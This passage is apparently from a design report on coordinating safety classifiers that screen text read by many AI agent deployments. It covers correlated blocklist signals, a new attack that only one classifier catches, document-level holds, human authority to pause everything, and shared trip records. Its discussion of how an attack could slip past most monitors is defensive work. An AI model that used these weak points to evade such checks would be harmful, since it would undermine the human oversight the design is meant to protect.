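The rule also has to recognise causes other than the classifier itself. If two classifiers block a page because of the same entry on a shared blocklist, the rule should count one signal. It should not count error messages from broken classifiers as signals, because they aren't evidence about the text. Otherwise, a network outage that made all five classifiers fail closed would look like five independent warnings.

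The design is weakest in a real emergency that only one classifier detects. Suppose a new kind of attack gets past the other four, and all 1,000 deployments read the text at an even rate over ten minutes. The shared classifier stops its 600 deployments, but this counts as only one signal, so the other 400 read the text and carry on. The old rule would have paused everyone after 3 minutes and 20 seconds, when about 133 of the 400 had read it, and protected the other 267. Emergencies like this may not be rare, because the best classifier is the most likely to recognise something new.

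One remedy is to put a hold on the document alone. Once ten deployments on one classifier had stopped, the system would block all other agents from opening the document for 15 minutes while a person read it. In the example, only about seven of the 400 would have opened it by then. At 1 false trip in 1,000, the five classifiers would cause about ten such holds a day. A single mistake could again affect every deployment, but only for one document and for a short time.

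If the person concludes that the danger is real, they need the authority to order the general pause on that one signal. Ghanem also leaves the final power to halt with people, since an attack may have compromised every automatic check. Several of Ghanem's criteria for how much to leave to machines are useful here, including how severe the consequences are, whether they are reversible and how much time there is. An attack that moves money within seconds may justify a pause before the review is complete, but if an attack changes draft documents, the pause can wait for the review.

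A system like this would also need shared records that identify the classifier behind each trip, its version, any blocklist entry and the text. A fingerprint could replace the text, but agents often extract the same page slightly differently. Exact matching would miss these cases, and looser matching could group unrelated documents. Vendors would also have to disclose whose classifier they use. If two vendors sold the same one under different names, the system would count a single mistake as two independent signals.
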